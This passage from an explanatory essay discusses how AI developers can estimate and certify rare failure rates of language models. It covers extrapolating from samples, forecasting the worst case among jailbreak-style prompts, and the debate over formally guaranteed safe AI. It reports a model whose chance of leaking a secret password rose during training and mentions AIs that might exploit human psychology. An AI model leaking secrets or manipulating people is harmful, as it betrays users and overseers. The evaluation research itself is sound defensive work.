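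The straight line can also miss some kinds of failure. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) used a similar extrapolation, and a commenter described how it could fail. Suppose the less safe model outputs "numbskull" more often than the real model does, but not "buffoon". The extrapolation follows the rate of "numbskull" down to one in a million but misses the rate at which the real model outputs "buffoon". Yang and colleagues likewise write that the weights of the failures their method found cannot be used to certify that it covered the others.

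These numbers are therefore estimates, not upper limits, and a certificate should present them that way:

> "We estimate that checker C would flag about one in 100,000 of the model's answers to prompt P. In published tests on short programs, this method's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases. The true rate may be much higher if the model can fail in ways that did not appear in our samples."

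### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues asked how dangerous the worst of the next hundred thousand prompts will be if a thousand test prompts look safe. For each test prompt, they measured the probability $p$ that a response shows the unwanted behaviour and converted it into the score $-\log(-\log p)$. They plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, fitted a straight line, and extended it to rarer scores.

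On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent of $p$ by the same number. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has $p=10^{-8}$ and the worst in a thousand has $p=10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst in ten thousand and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in a hundred thousand.

They tried this on prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for 19 dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the model, or prompts from a different distribution.

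The method can fail even if the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Such errors can occur when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set, so that the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If the dangerous kind makes up 0.32% of prompts, a test set of 44 will probably contain none, while 891 deployment prompts will almost certainly contain at least one.

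Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it, which reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. An accurate forecast is therefore evidence of safety only if it predicts a low probability of the unwanted output.

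For the prompts in the worked example, a certificate could say:

> "If the next 100,000 prompts come from the same distribution as the 1,000 we tested, we expect the worst of them to cause the failure in about 10% of attempts. In published tests, 28% of such forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten."

### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious guarantee than any of these certificates. It argues that developers of sufficiently risky or capable AI systems should have to demonstrate that the systems are safe, as builders of critical infrastructure do, and that research could make strong guarantees feasible. It calls for three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the system against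 both.

The aircraft-taxiing study has this structure on a small scale. Its world model includes the image generator, and its specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway. The world model was the weak point, because the study did not prove that the generated images match those from a real camera.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach, in particular against Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson objects to the idea that proofs could guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't require 0%, since the specification may allow some probability of harm.

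That reply makes the goal more modest, but proving that harm has a probability below one in a million still requires a world model that gives accurate probabilities. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. A sound model must include everything that can really happen, and it is only useful if it also excludes enough to prove something. The defenders want to cover AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, so the critic asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or even specify that an AI must not exploit it.

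Defenders also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a safety property holds, a formal proof of it exists. For a network with finitely many inputs, this is true even without the theorem, because running the network on every input proves the property. But that proof can have $2^n$ cases, and its existence doesn't help if it is too long to produce or check.

A commenter who agreed with much of the criticism still thought one part of the plan, using AI to secure software, was worth saving. Anthropic's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries have since strengthened that case. These proofs also rely on a world model, but it describes a processor, which engineers build to follow a written specification. Nobody has a comparable specification for the people who read an AI's answers, so the critics' objection still applies to harms that work through persuasion.

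Even a successful proof would only support a conditional certificate:

> "In world model W, the probability that this system causes harm H during one year of operation is at most one in a million, and checker K has confirmed the proof. The proof does not cover differences between W and the real world."
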